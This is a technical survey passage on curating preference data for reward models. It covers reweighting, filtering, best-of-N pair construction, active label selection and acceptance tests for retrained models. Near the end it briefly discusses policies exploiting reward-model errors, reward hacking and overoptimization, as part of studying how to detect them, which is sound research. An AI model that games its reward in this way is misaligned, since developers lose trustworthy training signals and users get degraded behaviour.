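Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learn weights from a small set of trusted pairs, called the target set. A formula computes each training pair's weight from its embedding. To fit the formula, they train the reward model for a while, calculate how a change in each weight would have affected the loss on the target set, adjust the formula, and repeat. The formula can also assign weights to new pairs, and weights learned with a small model can be reused to train a much larger one.

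They trained a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters on about 155,000 comparisons from users of Arena, the public leaderboard, with 6,796 science, mathematics and coding pairs as the target set. On a separate test set, the learned weights reduced the loss by 15% compared with ordinary training, to 0.578. This implies that ordinary training scored about 0.68, barely better than the 0.69 a model would get by scoring all responses equally. Training only on the pairs that the best competing method rated most useful gave 0.619.

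This is the strongest evidence so far that weights can improve a language-model reward, but the improvement is relative to the target set, and whoever labels that set settles the disputed questions. A developer concerned about PO could fill the set with unanimous pairs, spread over as many directions as possible. Weighting would then target the errors that PO forbids, although some reversals could remain even with a low average loss.

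### What reweighting costs

Suppose the worked example stands for 1,000 pairs of each disputed kind and 250 unanimous pairs, which corresponds to w = 0.25. Raising w to 1.25 means multiplying the weight of each unanimous pair by five, and the effective sample size falls from its original value of about 2,250 to

(2,000 + 250 × 5)² / (2,000 + 250 × 5²) ≈ 1,280.

Dividing each pair's loss by its length, as NormBT does, reduces the effective number of pairs to about 590. Weighting by group also reduces it. If a minority supplied 10% of the labels and the developer raises its share of the loss to half, the effective number of pairs falls to 36% of the original. In the earlier estimate for 768 dimensions, a tenfold drop in the number of pairs tripled the angular error. Capping the largest weights is often worthwhile because it limits this reduction, even though it leaves some imbalance.

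Reweighting cannot replace comparisons that the dataset lacks. In the flat-spectrum example, the votes split 60 to 40 along both axes, so θ is the same whatever weights the pairs have, and it always reverses the same unanimous directions. Giving the camps different weights does not help either, because it changes both gaps equally. Only new pairs between the axes would correct the fit.

If training updates the whole reward model and not just its final layer, the embeddings also change, so lengths and directions computed beforehand gradually become wrong. NormBT recomputes the distances in every batch, and its running average corrects for changes in their overall scale. It treats the weights as constants when computing gradients, so the model cannot lower the loss by pushing representations apart to shrink the weights. Balancing directions is harder because the weights depend on the whole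 dataset. A developer can recompute the weights periodically, or freeze the embedding and train only the final layer, which matches the theory but may reduce accuracy.

A developer combining these methods should handle repeated labels and near-identical pairs first, because length normalisation would magnify any noise in them. The developer can then normalise the lengths and solve for the remaining weights in a single quadratic program, with each group's share of the total as an additional linear constraint. Balancing directions after setting the group shares would change those shares.

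## Selecting, filtering and collecting pairs

Weights change how much each pair counts, but they cannot correct a wrong label or add a missing comparison. Developers therefore also delete pairs, reverse labels and collect new comparisons. With large public datasets, they usually rely on a reward model for most decisions about what to delete.

### Filtering 40 million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. It then trained eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

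The first stage of their filtering produced about a million pairs over eight rounds:

1. People label a small "gold" set. They use search engines to check facts and have a language model run any code, but they make the final judgement themselves.
2. Language models label a larger "silver" set, and the team trains a reward model on it.
3. The team tests this reward model on the gold set and retrieves unverified pairs that resemble the ones it found difficult. A gold pair that the model gets wrong brings in eight new pairs. One that it gets right with 60% confidence brings in four, and one with 90% confidence brings in one.
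4. Several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples, and the team combines their answers. The next round starts from the enlarged sets.

The second stage involves no people. The best reward model from the first stage scores the remaining tens of millions of pairs. If it gives the recorded label a probability above one half, the pair stays as it is. Otherwise, language models judge the pair again. Another check uses a gold reward model, which the team trained only on human-verified pairs. To pass, a recorded label must agree with the gold model and with either the language models or the best first-stage model. About 5 million pairs passed this check without further labelling. For one experimental model, Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels of discarded pairs and added them to the training data.

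| Reward model | Parameters | Average score on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, the best earlier open model they tested | 70 billion | 73.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 1.7 billion | 75.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 8 billion | 85.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 with reversed pairs added | 8 billion | 88.6 |

Quantity alone did not produce these gains. In a test with an early, 16-million-pair version of the dataset, a model trained with 12 million additional unfiltered pairs did no better than one trained on only the small starting set. With filtering, about 290,000 pairs were enough to train a model that beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

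Human work contributed the most. In an experiment on the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs added 0.9 points to what they achieved alone. A separate experiment varied the help that annotators received. The score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they also saw notes on what a good answer needed, and to 74.2 when they could use search engines and other tools. This suggests that much of the benefit came from catching factual and coding errors, which are the least controversial reasons to change a label.

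### Filtering by quality, reward and task

Djuhera and colleagues used their audit of five open datasets to build a smaller mixture, UltraMix. They trained language models on it directly with DPO, so their results do not measure reward models. Their first recipe kept a pair if it met three conditions:

- A language model had rated the prompt good or excellent, and harder than "very easy".
- A separate reward model scored the chosen response above the rejected one.
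- The chosen response's score was above the 25th percentile for its dataset, or the 80th percentile for the coding dataset, which might otherwise have taken up too much of the mixture.

After removing duplicates, Djuhera and colleagues had 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. The average score rose slightly, but both of the main test models got worse at coding and at following instructions. The filter had cut the share of information-seeking prompts from 48.6% in TuluDPO to 28.5%, and the share of reasoning prompts from 19.0% to 5.8%. So they added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, and then 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with high reward scores but only average prompts.

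| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, average of 14 benchmarks | Qwen-2.5-7B, average of 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The final mixture also had the highest average on six other models. It is less clear that the last 3,000 pairs caused the last improvement. According to the published figures, they raised the information-seeking share from 33.4% to 38.7%, but adding 3,000 pairs to 187,000 could raise it to at most about 34.5%. Either the shares are wrong or something else changed between the two mixtures.

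### What these filters do to disagreement

Both recipes use agreement with a reward model to decide which labels to trust. The main objection is that this can delete minority judgements and entrench the model's errors.

In the medicine example, suppose a dataset has 100 labels comparing A with B, with 60 for A and 40 for B. A filter model that ranks A first would delete the 40 labels for B, making the pair look unanimous. Training would then keep widening the score gap, which the original labels would have held at 0.41. Ordinary training on all three pairs ranks B above A, as shown earlier, so a filter model trained that way would instead delete the majority, the 60 labels for A.

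The two-axis dataset with the flat spectrum shows how filtering can preserve an error. Its fitted reward gave a negative score to the direction (1, −1.5), although both camps prefer it. Suppose the developer collects new labels in this direction to correct the error, then filters them with the old model. Every new label contradicts the model, so the filter deletes them all. Flipping the labels instead of deleting them would be worse, because the next model would learn the same error from apparently unanimous data.

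Liu and colleagues' pipeline partly addresses this concern. When a pair's label conflicts with the best reward model, the pipeline judges the pair again instead of deleting it immediately. The gold model is trained only on human-verified labels, and the retrieval step targets the reward model's mistakes. They also argue that their process identifies incorrect preferences, because adding the reversed pairs improved the results at every stage. The filtering did not stop the model from predicting typical human choices. On PPE Preference, a benchmark of real human preferences, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.3, compared with 62.2 for their previous model of that size.

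However, reversing honest minority votes would also improve such scores. If 60% of people prefer A, a model that always picks A will match 60% of individual votes, and no model can do better without knowing who is voting. A higher score therefore shows that the data better predict the usual answer, not that the discarded labels were mistakes.

Some indirect evidence supports the objection. The first UltraMix recipe unintentionally changed the balance of tasks, which its designers later corrected. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues described earlier, training only on pairs where several reward models agreed with the label preserved harmlessness but lost most of the gain in helpfulness. Neither result directly measures how many minority judgements a filter removes.

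A developer can check whether a filter is deleting labeling errors or real disagreement by drawing a few hundred deleted pairs at random and collecting five fresh labels on each. If 95% of people would reject a pair's recorded label, all five fresh labels will contradict it about 77% of the time. If opinion is split 60 to 40, all five will agree only about 9% of the time. A high rate of split results means that the filter is deleting real disagreement.

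It is safer to filter each voter's labels separately, for example by checking harmlessness labels only against a harmlessness reward model. This removes labels that seem inconsistent with their own principle without removing conflicts between principles. Liu and colleagues already use a language model to mark how objective and controversial each pair is. A developer could use these marks to filter pairs about questions of fact strictly and leave controversial pairs to people.

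Dropping ties has a milder effect of the same kind. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) built a reward model for NVIDIA after removing the HelpSteer3 pairs that annotators had rated about equal, which reduced the dataset from 40,000 pairs to 36,000. A tie is evidence that the gap between the two responses' scores should be small, and a developer can keep that evidence by counting the tie as half a vote for each response.

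### How best-of-N sampling shapes the reward

The way developers generate pairs also affects what a reward model learns. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to a prompt, and a judge picks the best as the chosen response. The rejected response is either the worst or a random pick from the rest. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what reward a model learns from such pairs if there is a single true ranking and the judge makes no mistakes.

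They get an exact answer when the rejected response comes from a separate random draw. With unlimited data and free scores, Bradley-Terry training gives response y the score

r(y) = log(P_best(y) / P_base(y)) + constant.

P_base(y) is the probability that the language model writes y, and P_best(y) is the probability that y is the best of N responses. If F(y) is the chance that a random response is no better than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it is strictly worse, then

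P_best(y) = F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ.

The learned reward always ranks responses correctly, but the gaps between its scores depend only on N and on how common the responses are. Suppose a language model writes a good answer 20% of the time, a medium one 50% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time.

| N | Gap between good and medium | Gap between medium and bad | Share of pairs that compare medium with bad |
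|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 1.30 | 34% |
| 8 | 2.52 | 7.34 | 7% |

These gaps would be the same whether the bad answer was slightly disappointing or dangerous. Reinforcement learning uses the sizes of the gaps, so raising N from 2 to 8 also makes the reward much steeper.

In practice, both responses come from the same N candidates, so the chosen one is always better. Widening the reward gap between them then always lowers the loss, and the learned gap depends on the limits of the reward model. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, for a suitably bounded model, the learned gaps approach those from separate draws as N grows.

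A larger N gives wider gaps, which tolerate more estimation error, but the pairs increasingly compare the very best responses with everything else, and comparisons among the rest become rare. In a synthetic test with more than 8,000 pairs, N = 2 matched or beat larger values, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10%. With real prompts from UltraFeedback and an existing reward model as the judge, larger values helped when there were few pairs and made little difference when there were many. In that test, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, although the latter needed only half as many generated responses.

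Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce. A knockout tournament needs N − 1 comparisons to find the best of N responses, or 15 for N = 16. They give the number of comparisons as about log₂N, which is actually the number of rounds. The 2,048 pairs would need 30,720 judgements, while the 8,192 simple pairs need one each. The advice holds only if a judge can pick the best of sixteen responses at a glance, as may be possible with images.

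They also find that the gap between two responses grows faster with N when the language model produces many responses of intermediate quality. On safety data, making mediocre responses more common improved accuracy in separating harmful from acceptable answers, and making high-scoring responses more common reduced it.

This analysis leaves out disagreement. Suppose each of the five voters in the medicine example sees all three responses and picks the best. Three rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The table shows the number of recorded votes, including both possible "random" rejections for each voter.

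| Construction | A against B | A against C | B against C | Learned order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 3–2 | 3–2 | 5–0 | B, A, C |
| Best against random | 3–2 | 3–0 | 2–0 | A, B, C |
| Best against worst | 0–2 | 3–0 | No votes | B, A, C |

Suppose five voters rank three responses from best to worst. Three rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Pairing each voter's best response with their worst makes the voters look unanimous for B over A, because the three who prefer A never compare it with B. It also never compares B with C, the only pair on which everyone agrees. Pairing each voter's best response with a random other response keeps the split between A and B but leaves out the two votes for C over A. If voters disagree, a developer who needs to know which pairs are unanimous should have them judge a random sample of all the pairs.

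### Making the rejected response harder

Some datasets pair a strong model's response with a weaker model's and label the strong model's as preferred. This avoids having to judge each pair, but a reward model can then learn to recognise the strong model's style. Geometrically, the difference vectors share a component that distinguishes the two models, and training can move θ in that direction.

Wang and colleagues did the reverse for part of their 82,000-pair dataset, following an earlier method. A language model rewrote each prompt to be slightly off topic, and the stronger model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, answered the rewritten prompt. Its fluent but misdirected answer became the rejected response. The weaker model, the older DeepSeek-V3, answered the original prompt, and its answer became the chosen response. Wang and colleagues also tried asking strong models for answers with subtle errors, but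 this did not work.

The final reward model uses a 72-billion-parameter language model as its base and scored 95.2 on RewardBench. The ablations compared base models, so they do not show how much the reversed pairs contributed. A reward model trained only on reversed pairs could learn to prefer the weaker model's style. Including pairs in both directions removes this cue.

Hard rejected responses can also help with PO. An answer to the wrong question is worse under almost any principle, so the principles should mostly agree on these pairs. But if the two responses in a pair have similar embeddings, their difference vector is short, so the pair has little influence in ordinary training and may need the length correction described in the previous section.

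### Choosing the next pair to label

When labels are expensive, a developer can choose the pairs that would reveal most about the reward vector. Statisticians call this optimal experimental design. For a linear Bradley-Terry reward, the labelled pairs have the Fisher information matrix

J = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where xᵢ is the difference vector of pair i and pᵢ is the predicted probability that its first response wins. With many labels, the inverse of J gives the variances and covariances of the errors in θ. D-optimal design makes the determinant of J as large as possible, which minimises the volume of the region in which θ probably lies. Adding a pair x multiplies the determinant by

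1 + p(1 − p)xᵀJ⁻¹x,

so the best next pair has the largest value of p(1 − p)xᵀJ⁻¹x. The factor xᵀJ⁻¹x is large for directions that the existing pairs cover poorly, and p(1 − p) is largest when the outcome is uncertain.

Suppose the current estimate is θ = (0, 1), and the dataset has 90 pairs with difference vector (1, 0) and 10 with (0, 1). Then J is diagonal, with entries 22.5 and 1.97.

| Candidate pair | Predicted probability | Increase in the determinant |
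|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 50% | 1% |
| (0, 1) | 73% | 10% |
| (0, 2) | 88% | 21% |
| (0, 6) | 99.8% | 5% |

The first axis is already well covered, so another pair along it adds almost no information. Along the second axis, a longer vector adds more information until the outcome becomes too predictable. A developer who plans to normalise vector lengths in training should also normalise them when selecting pairs. Otherwise, the selection will favour pairs with long vectors even though their length no longer adds information in training.

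Shen, Sun and Ton (*Reviving The Classics*, 2025) tested this method on neural reward models. When choosing pairs, they treated the features in the last layer as fixed embeddings. They used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they assembled 20,000 candidate pairs, selected between 125 and 1,000 for labelling, and retrained the whole reward model. They judged eight selection methods by how well the resulting reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt. D-optimal selection gave the best and most stable results, whether or not it took earlier pairs into account. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining also helped.

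In a two-dimensional simulation, D-optimal selection compared many different points with a few common reference points. Choosing pairs with the most uncertain predictions mostly produced pairs with nearly equal rewards, and choosing pairs with the largest predicted differences repeatedly compared extreme points with the rest.

A separate reward model supplied all the labels in the main experiments, so there was effectively one source of preferences. Relying on a reward model also limits how far another finding applies, that comparing responses to different prompts made labelling more efficient. Such pairs can differ in directions that may not occur within any single prompt. A reward model can score them easily, but a person may not have a meaningful answer when asked whether a poem is better than a tax calculation.

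Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, criticise D-optimal design for reducing uncertainty that does not affect any ranking. Suppose the confidence interval for one pair's score gap runs from 0.5 to 3.5, and that for another runs from −0.3 to 0.5. The first interval is wider, but the preferred response is already clear. Zhao and Jun's simple method therefore picks the pair with the largest value of

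(half the width of the confidence interval) − |estimated score gap|.

This gives 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 for the first pair and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for the second, so the method picks the second. They prove that the method can need far fewer labels than a standard design. In an example with d perpendicular pairs, where one pair has a small score gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1, the standard design needs on the order of d/ε² labels and theirs needs about d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also report better accuracy for the same number of labels on real preference data.

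A second, more elaborate method is guaranteed to rank every listed pair correctly with high probability. The proof requires the developer to label all the selected pairs again at the end, because the earlier labels influenced which pairs the method selected. The proof also assumes that one true reward vector generates all the labels.

When voters disagree, that assumption can direct labeling to the wrong pairs. If a population splits 51 to 49 on a pair, the true gap is close to zero, and determining which side is ahead takes nearly 10,000 labels. Zhao and Jun's rule would keep collecting labels for such pairs, although PO does not require either ranking.

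### Looking for untested agreement

D-optimal design does not guarantee PO either. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a classical theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz that gives a test for a D-optimal design when the factor p(1 − p) is left out. The largest value of xᵀM⁻¹x over all available pairs must equal the number of dimensions, where M is the average of xxᵀ over the chosen pairs. If every unit vector is available, uniformly distributed directions pass this test. Equal numbers of pairs along each axis also pass, but in the two-axis dataset that arrangement led training to reverse half of the unanimous directions.

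Including p(1 − p) helps in this example. J is equally large in every direction, so D-optimal selection picks the unit vector with the most uncertain outcome, which is (0.71, −0.71). Both camps happen to prefer this direction. If the developer adds nine such labels for every hundred existing ones, the fitted reward satisfies PO in every direction. But this candidate scores only 4% higher than another pair along an axis, so a little sampling error could change the choice. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) describes an alternative, E-optimal design, which maximises the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix and so favours the direction with the least information. Here both eigenvalues are equal, so no direction has less information than the others.

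A more direct method is to keep the voters separate:

1. Fit a reward vector to each principle's labels, and compute its confidence interval for the score gap on every candidate pair.
2. Discard candidates on which two principles clearly disagree, since they cannot be unanimous.
3. Among the rest, look for pairs on which all the principles could still agree and the pooled reward is either nearly tied or at risk of ranking them the wrong way.
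4. Label these pairs under the principle that is least certain. If the answer shows disagreement, move on. If all the principles agree, add the pair to the training data with a label from each.

In the two-axis dataset, the first camp prefers both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second camp rejects both, so any direction with two positive coordinates divides them. When the coordinates have opposite signs, the existing labels do not determine what either camp prefers. All the unanimous directions are in this region, where a random pair is unanimous 59% of the time, compared with 30% overall.

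The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats choosing the annotator as part of the same design problem and describes methods that select conversations and annotators together. It also cautions that researchers have not fully studied how well these local approximations work for deep reward models. If training changes the embedding, a pair chosen to fill a gap may no longer fill it.

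The search for untested agreement appears to have no published guarantee. Zhao and Jun's theorem covers the case of one true reward vector, and Hollender and Kraiczy's covers uniform directions, which pairs no longer have after selection. The search can find only directions in which the developer has readable responses to compare. Sampling more responses per prompt enlarges the pool, and the developer can write responses by hand to fill important gaps. Because the selection favours some directions, the developer should also keep a random sample of pairs and recompute the weights before training.

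## Checking whether the retrained reward model improved

After changing the weights, labels or pairs and retraining the reward model, a developer has to decide whether the new model should replace the old one. The developer can't decide this by comparing training losses, because a new set of pairs or weights defines a new loss. The acceptance test below compares how often the two models reverse unanimous pairs, how each voter fares on disputed pairs, and how language models trained on the two rewards behave. The developer should set the thresholds for passing before retraining, including a tolerated reversal rate, since exact PO is usually unattainable with finite data.

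### Two sets of test pairs

The first set comes from the existing data. Before any filtering or weighting, the developer sets aside a random sample of prompts with all their pairs, then labels each pair under every principle. The test needs both the unanimous and the disputed pairs.

The second set uses new prompts, with responses sampled from the language model that the reward model will train. The developer pairs the responses at random and again labels each pair under every principle. If a quarter of the pairs are unanimous, as in the deliberation data, finding 1,600 unanimous pairs takes about 6,400 candidates. With five principles, this requires at most 32,000 judgements. The developer can make fewer by stopping work on a pair at the first disagreement, unless the test of disputed pairs needs that pair.

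A cheaper method is to have a language model deliberately write a good response and a bad one. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs made this way, each with one response that follows a particular user's criteria and one that avoids them. Human annotators scored the two kinds of response at about 4.9 and 1.5 out of 5 on those criteria. The rejected responses also scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower on helpfulness, so the pairs did not completely isolate personal preference. Planted faults may also differ from real ones, which is why *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used only naturally sampled responses. Written pairs are more useful as a supplement, for example to test a principle that rarely matters in sampled responses.

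Labelling errors can obscure the result. If pairs split four to one are as common as truly unanimous ones, the 10% error rate per label considered earlier means that about 10% of the pairs that look unanimous under five principles are really split four to one. If the reward model sides with the dissenting principle on a fifth of these, the measured reversal rate rises by two percentage points. The developer can remove most of this error by relabelling every pair that either model reverses, without telling the labellers which model it was, and dropping any disputed pairs from the test for both models.

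### How many unanimous pairs the test needs

The reversal rate is the share of unanimous pairs on which the reward model fails to score the preferred response higher. A tie counts as a failure, because PO requires a strictly higher reward. Nasipuri and colleagues reported rates of 0.44% to 2.24% on training pairs, so a fall from 2% to 1% is a realistic improvement.

Both models should score the same pairs. Let b be the share that only the old model reverses and c the share that only the new model reverses. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about

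n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c) / (b − c)²

pairs. Pairs that both models reverse don't affect the difference, so the answer depends on how much their reversals overlap.

| Overlap when the rate falls from 2% to 1% | b | c | Unanimous pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old model also reverses every pair that the new one reverses | 1% | 0% | 785 |
| The old model reverses half of them | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1,570 |
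| The two models' reversals are unrelated | 1.98% | 0.98% | 2,320 |

Nobody knows the overlap in advance, so 2,300 pairs is a safe target. With 500 pairs, we would expect about ten reversals in one direction and five in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Suppose the old model reverses 46 of 2,300 pairs and the new one reverses 23, including 11 that both reverse. The separate 95% intervals for their reversal rates are 1.5–2.7% and 0.7–1.5%. The old model alone reverses 35 pairs and the new model alone reverses 12, so the paired difference is 23 pairs, or 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 1.6 points.

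These figures assume one pair per prompt. With four pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.2 between their results, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, to about 3,700. The interval should then come from resampling whole prompts with replacement, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does for its policy scores. Resampling prompts does not capture the randomness of training, so the developer should also train each version with several random seeds.

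### A plain run and a score for each voter

The effect of curation can be measured by comparing the retrained model with a control model that has the same base model, settings and number of pairs, but no curation. The old model is not a sufficient baseline, because the new one may have had more data or longer training. If a filter kept 60,000 of 100,000 pairs, the control is trained on 60,000 of the 100,000 chosen at random. Training another model on all 100,000 shows whether filtering was better than keeping every pair. If the developer selected 5,000 new pairs for labelling, the control is trained on 5,000 new pairs chosen at random. For reweighting, the control is trained on the same pairs with equal weights.

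Keeping the training settings fixed matters because changing them can affect the results. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models and found that the base model largely determined the results in some domains, such as mathematics, and that a second pass through the data sometimes helped.

The developer should then report the model's accuracy for each voter, separately on unanimous and disputed pairs. On pairs where two voters disagree, the model's accuracies for the two add up to 100%. Suppose 60% of voters disagree with the other 40% on 1,000 test pairs, and retraining raises the share of pairs on which the model matches the majority from 60% to 75%. Accuracy on individual votes rises from 52% to 55%, but accuracy for the minority falls from 40% to 25%.

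Such a fall may be intended, since the developer may have wanted to correct an overrepresented group. The thresholds should therefore specify the intended split and how much accuracy any voter may lose. Ruling out a loss of more than two percentage points takes about 2,000 pairs per voter if the old and retrained models are equally accurate and disagree on a tenth of the pairs. The worst result deserves the most attention. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations of a reward model predict the trained policy better than its average performance does.

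### What public benchmarks measure

RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark, measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses in chat, safety and reasoning. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the model must score one good response above three worse ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The prompts cover six domains, including factual accuracy and precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u".

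One part of Frick and colleagues' benchmark, PPE, contains 16,038 pairs with votes from 6,120 Chatbot Arena users. The other contains 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses, and answers that a program can check. The best model reached 76% on Personalized RewardBench, but Ma and colleagues did not show the models the users' histories in the main test. The result therefore largely reflects how far personal criteria overlap with general quality.

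None of these benchmarks records how voters with different values judged the same pair. The wrong and off-topic answers in RewardBench 2 test some preferences that are probably unanimous, but the benchmark leaves out subtler unanimous pairs and cannot show which voter's preference prevails on disputed ones. It is also too small to distinguish models with similar scores, since sampling error alone is roughly two points either way for a model that scores around 75.

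A test of unanimous pairs doesn't penalise a model for scoring equally good responses differently. RewardBench 2 checks for this with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where the score gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the spread among right ones. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that many popular reward models score equally good responses differently, and that grouping scores into clusters reduced reward hacking. Clustering can also put both responses in a unanimous pair into the same cluster, so a developer who uses it should rerun the reversal test on the clustered scores.

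### Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained policy?

Whether the retrained reward model improved depends on how the developer uses the reward. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses on seven tasks. The models' average performance on these tasks correlated at 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

Malik and colleagues also used 17 of the reward models to train language models with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Here the benchmark helped only to identify weak reward models. Reward models that scored from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies, as long as they matched the training set-up. When the reward model and the policy came from different base models, the policy was often much worse, even if the reward model had a top score. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for a good policy, and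 they advise developers to copy a strong reward model's recipe instead of using the model itself.

Evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with 13 reward models each and used a separate reward model as the ground truth. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing. The two scored within one point of each other on each of three benchmarks, but the policy trained with one kept improving while the policy trained with the other collapsed. The reward model behind the collapse more often chose the right response for a wrong reason, such as its formatting. On one benchmark, this happened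 in 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other model. This is a single comparison, and another language model judged the reasons.

Picking the best of 16 responses requires only a correct ranking of responses that the language model already produces. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, and it changes which responses the model produces. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that training is slow when a reward model gives a policy's responses nearly equal scores, however accurate the ranking. This probably happened in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where a reward model with 8 billion parameters had strong accuracy on a fixed test but scored the responses within each sampled group almost equally. A reward model with 1.7 billion parameters trained a better policy. The comparison of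 scores covered only eight groups of four responses.

Shang and colleagues add that errors on responses the policy almost never produces have little effect, as do most errors on responses that score below the policy's current average. Some errors even help. In one simulation, a common response with a reward of 0.8 slowed progress towards a rare one with a reward of 1, and wrongly giving the common response a reward of −1 removed the delay. They therefore tried a version of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if the dispreferred responses all score below the policy's average. This version usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4.

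This suggests that the acceptance test should separately report reversals in which the worse response scores above the policy's average, because those can push the policy towards something every voter considers worse. The other reversals still violate PO and could matter once the policy has changed. Public benchmarks are best used to catch a large, unintended loss of general ability, and a gain of a point or two on them is not a reason to accept the new model.

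### Testing the policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against judging a policy only by the reward model that trained it, since training exploits that model's errors. The developer should instead train one policy with the original reward model and another with the retrained one, using the same starting model and prompts. The two policies should be compared at a similar distance from the starting model, because reweighting can change the reward's scale.

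For each new prompt, every voter compares a response from the new policy with one from the old policy. The developer reports each voter's length-adjusted win rate, the share of prompts on which all voters prefer the new policy, and the share on which all prefer the old one. About 800 prompts are enough to distinguish a 55% win rate from 50%. With 100 prompts, the win rate is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

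Results at a single point in training can mislead. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that optimising a learned reward usually improves true quality for a while, but quality often then falls while the reward keeps rising. The developer should therefore label some of the policy's own response pairs at several points in training and recompute the reversal rate at each. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) makes a similar check on questions with known answers, comparing the reward with true correctness on all 25,600 responses from each training run.

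A check that takes fewer resources can come first. Frick and colleagues draw up to 32 responses from a language model, select the one the reward model scores highest, and plot its true quality against the number drawn. If quality falls as the number rises, the reward model gives high scores to some bad responses, which are more likely to appear in a larger sample.

### Improvements that mislead

A lower reversal rate can hide several kinds of damage, each of which a particular figure exposes.

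- The developer dropped disputed pairs or minority labels. The figure to check is the Bradley-Terry loss on held-out disputed pairs, with all their original votes. If a pair splits 60 to 40 and the predicted share for the majority's choice rises from 60% to 90%, accuracy stays the same but the average loss rises from 0.67 to 0.98. The developer should first correct any change in the reward's overall scale.
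- The same judge filtered the training data and labelled the test. Suppose a judge that likes long answers gets 5% of unanimous pairs the wrong way round. A reward model that copies it perfectly will show no reversals on the judge's test and 5% on one labelled by people. The telling figure is the reversal rate on pairs labelled by people, or failing that by an unrelated model.
- The developer tuned the weights on the test set. If 20 weightings all have a true reversal rate of 2% and make unrelated errors, the best will typically show about 1.2% on 1,000 pairs. The reversal rate on a sealed set that the developer opens only once exposes this. A good score on the gold set of Liu and colleagues would prove little, because they also used it to choose checkpoints and steer the filtering. They therefore had a separate human-labelled set for checking each round, whose scores did not affect the process.
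- One voter gained at another's expense. The average can rise when this happens, as in the two-camp example. The figure to check is the largest fall in any voter's accuracy on disputed pairs, followed by the lowest win rate that any voter gives the new policy.
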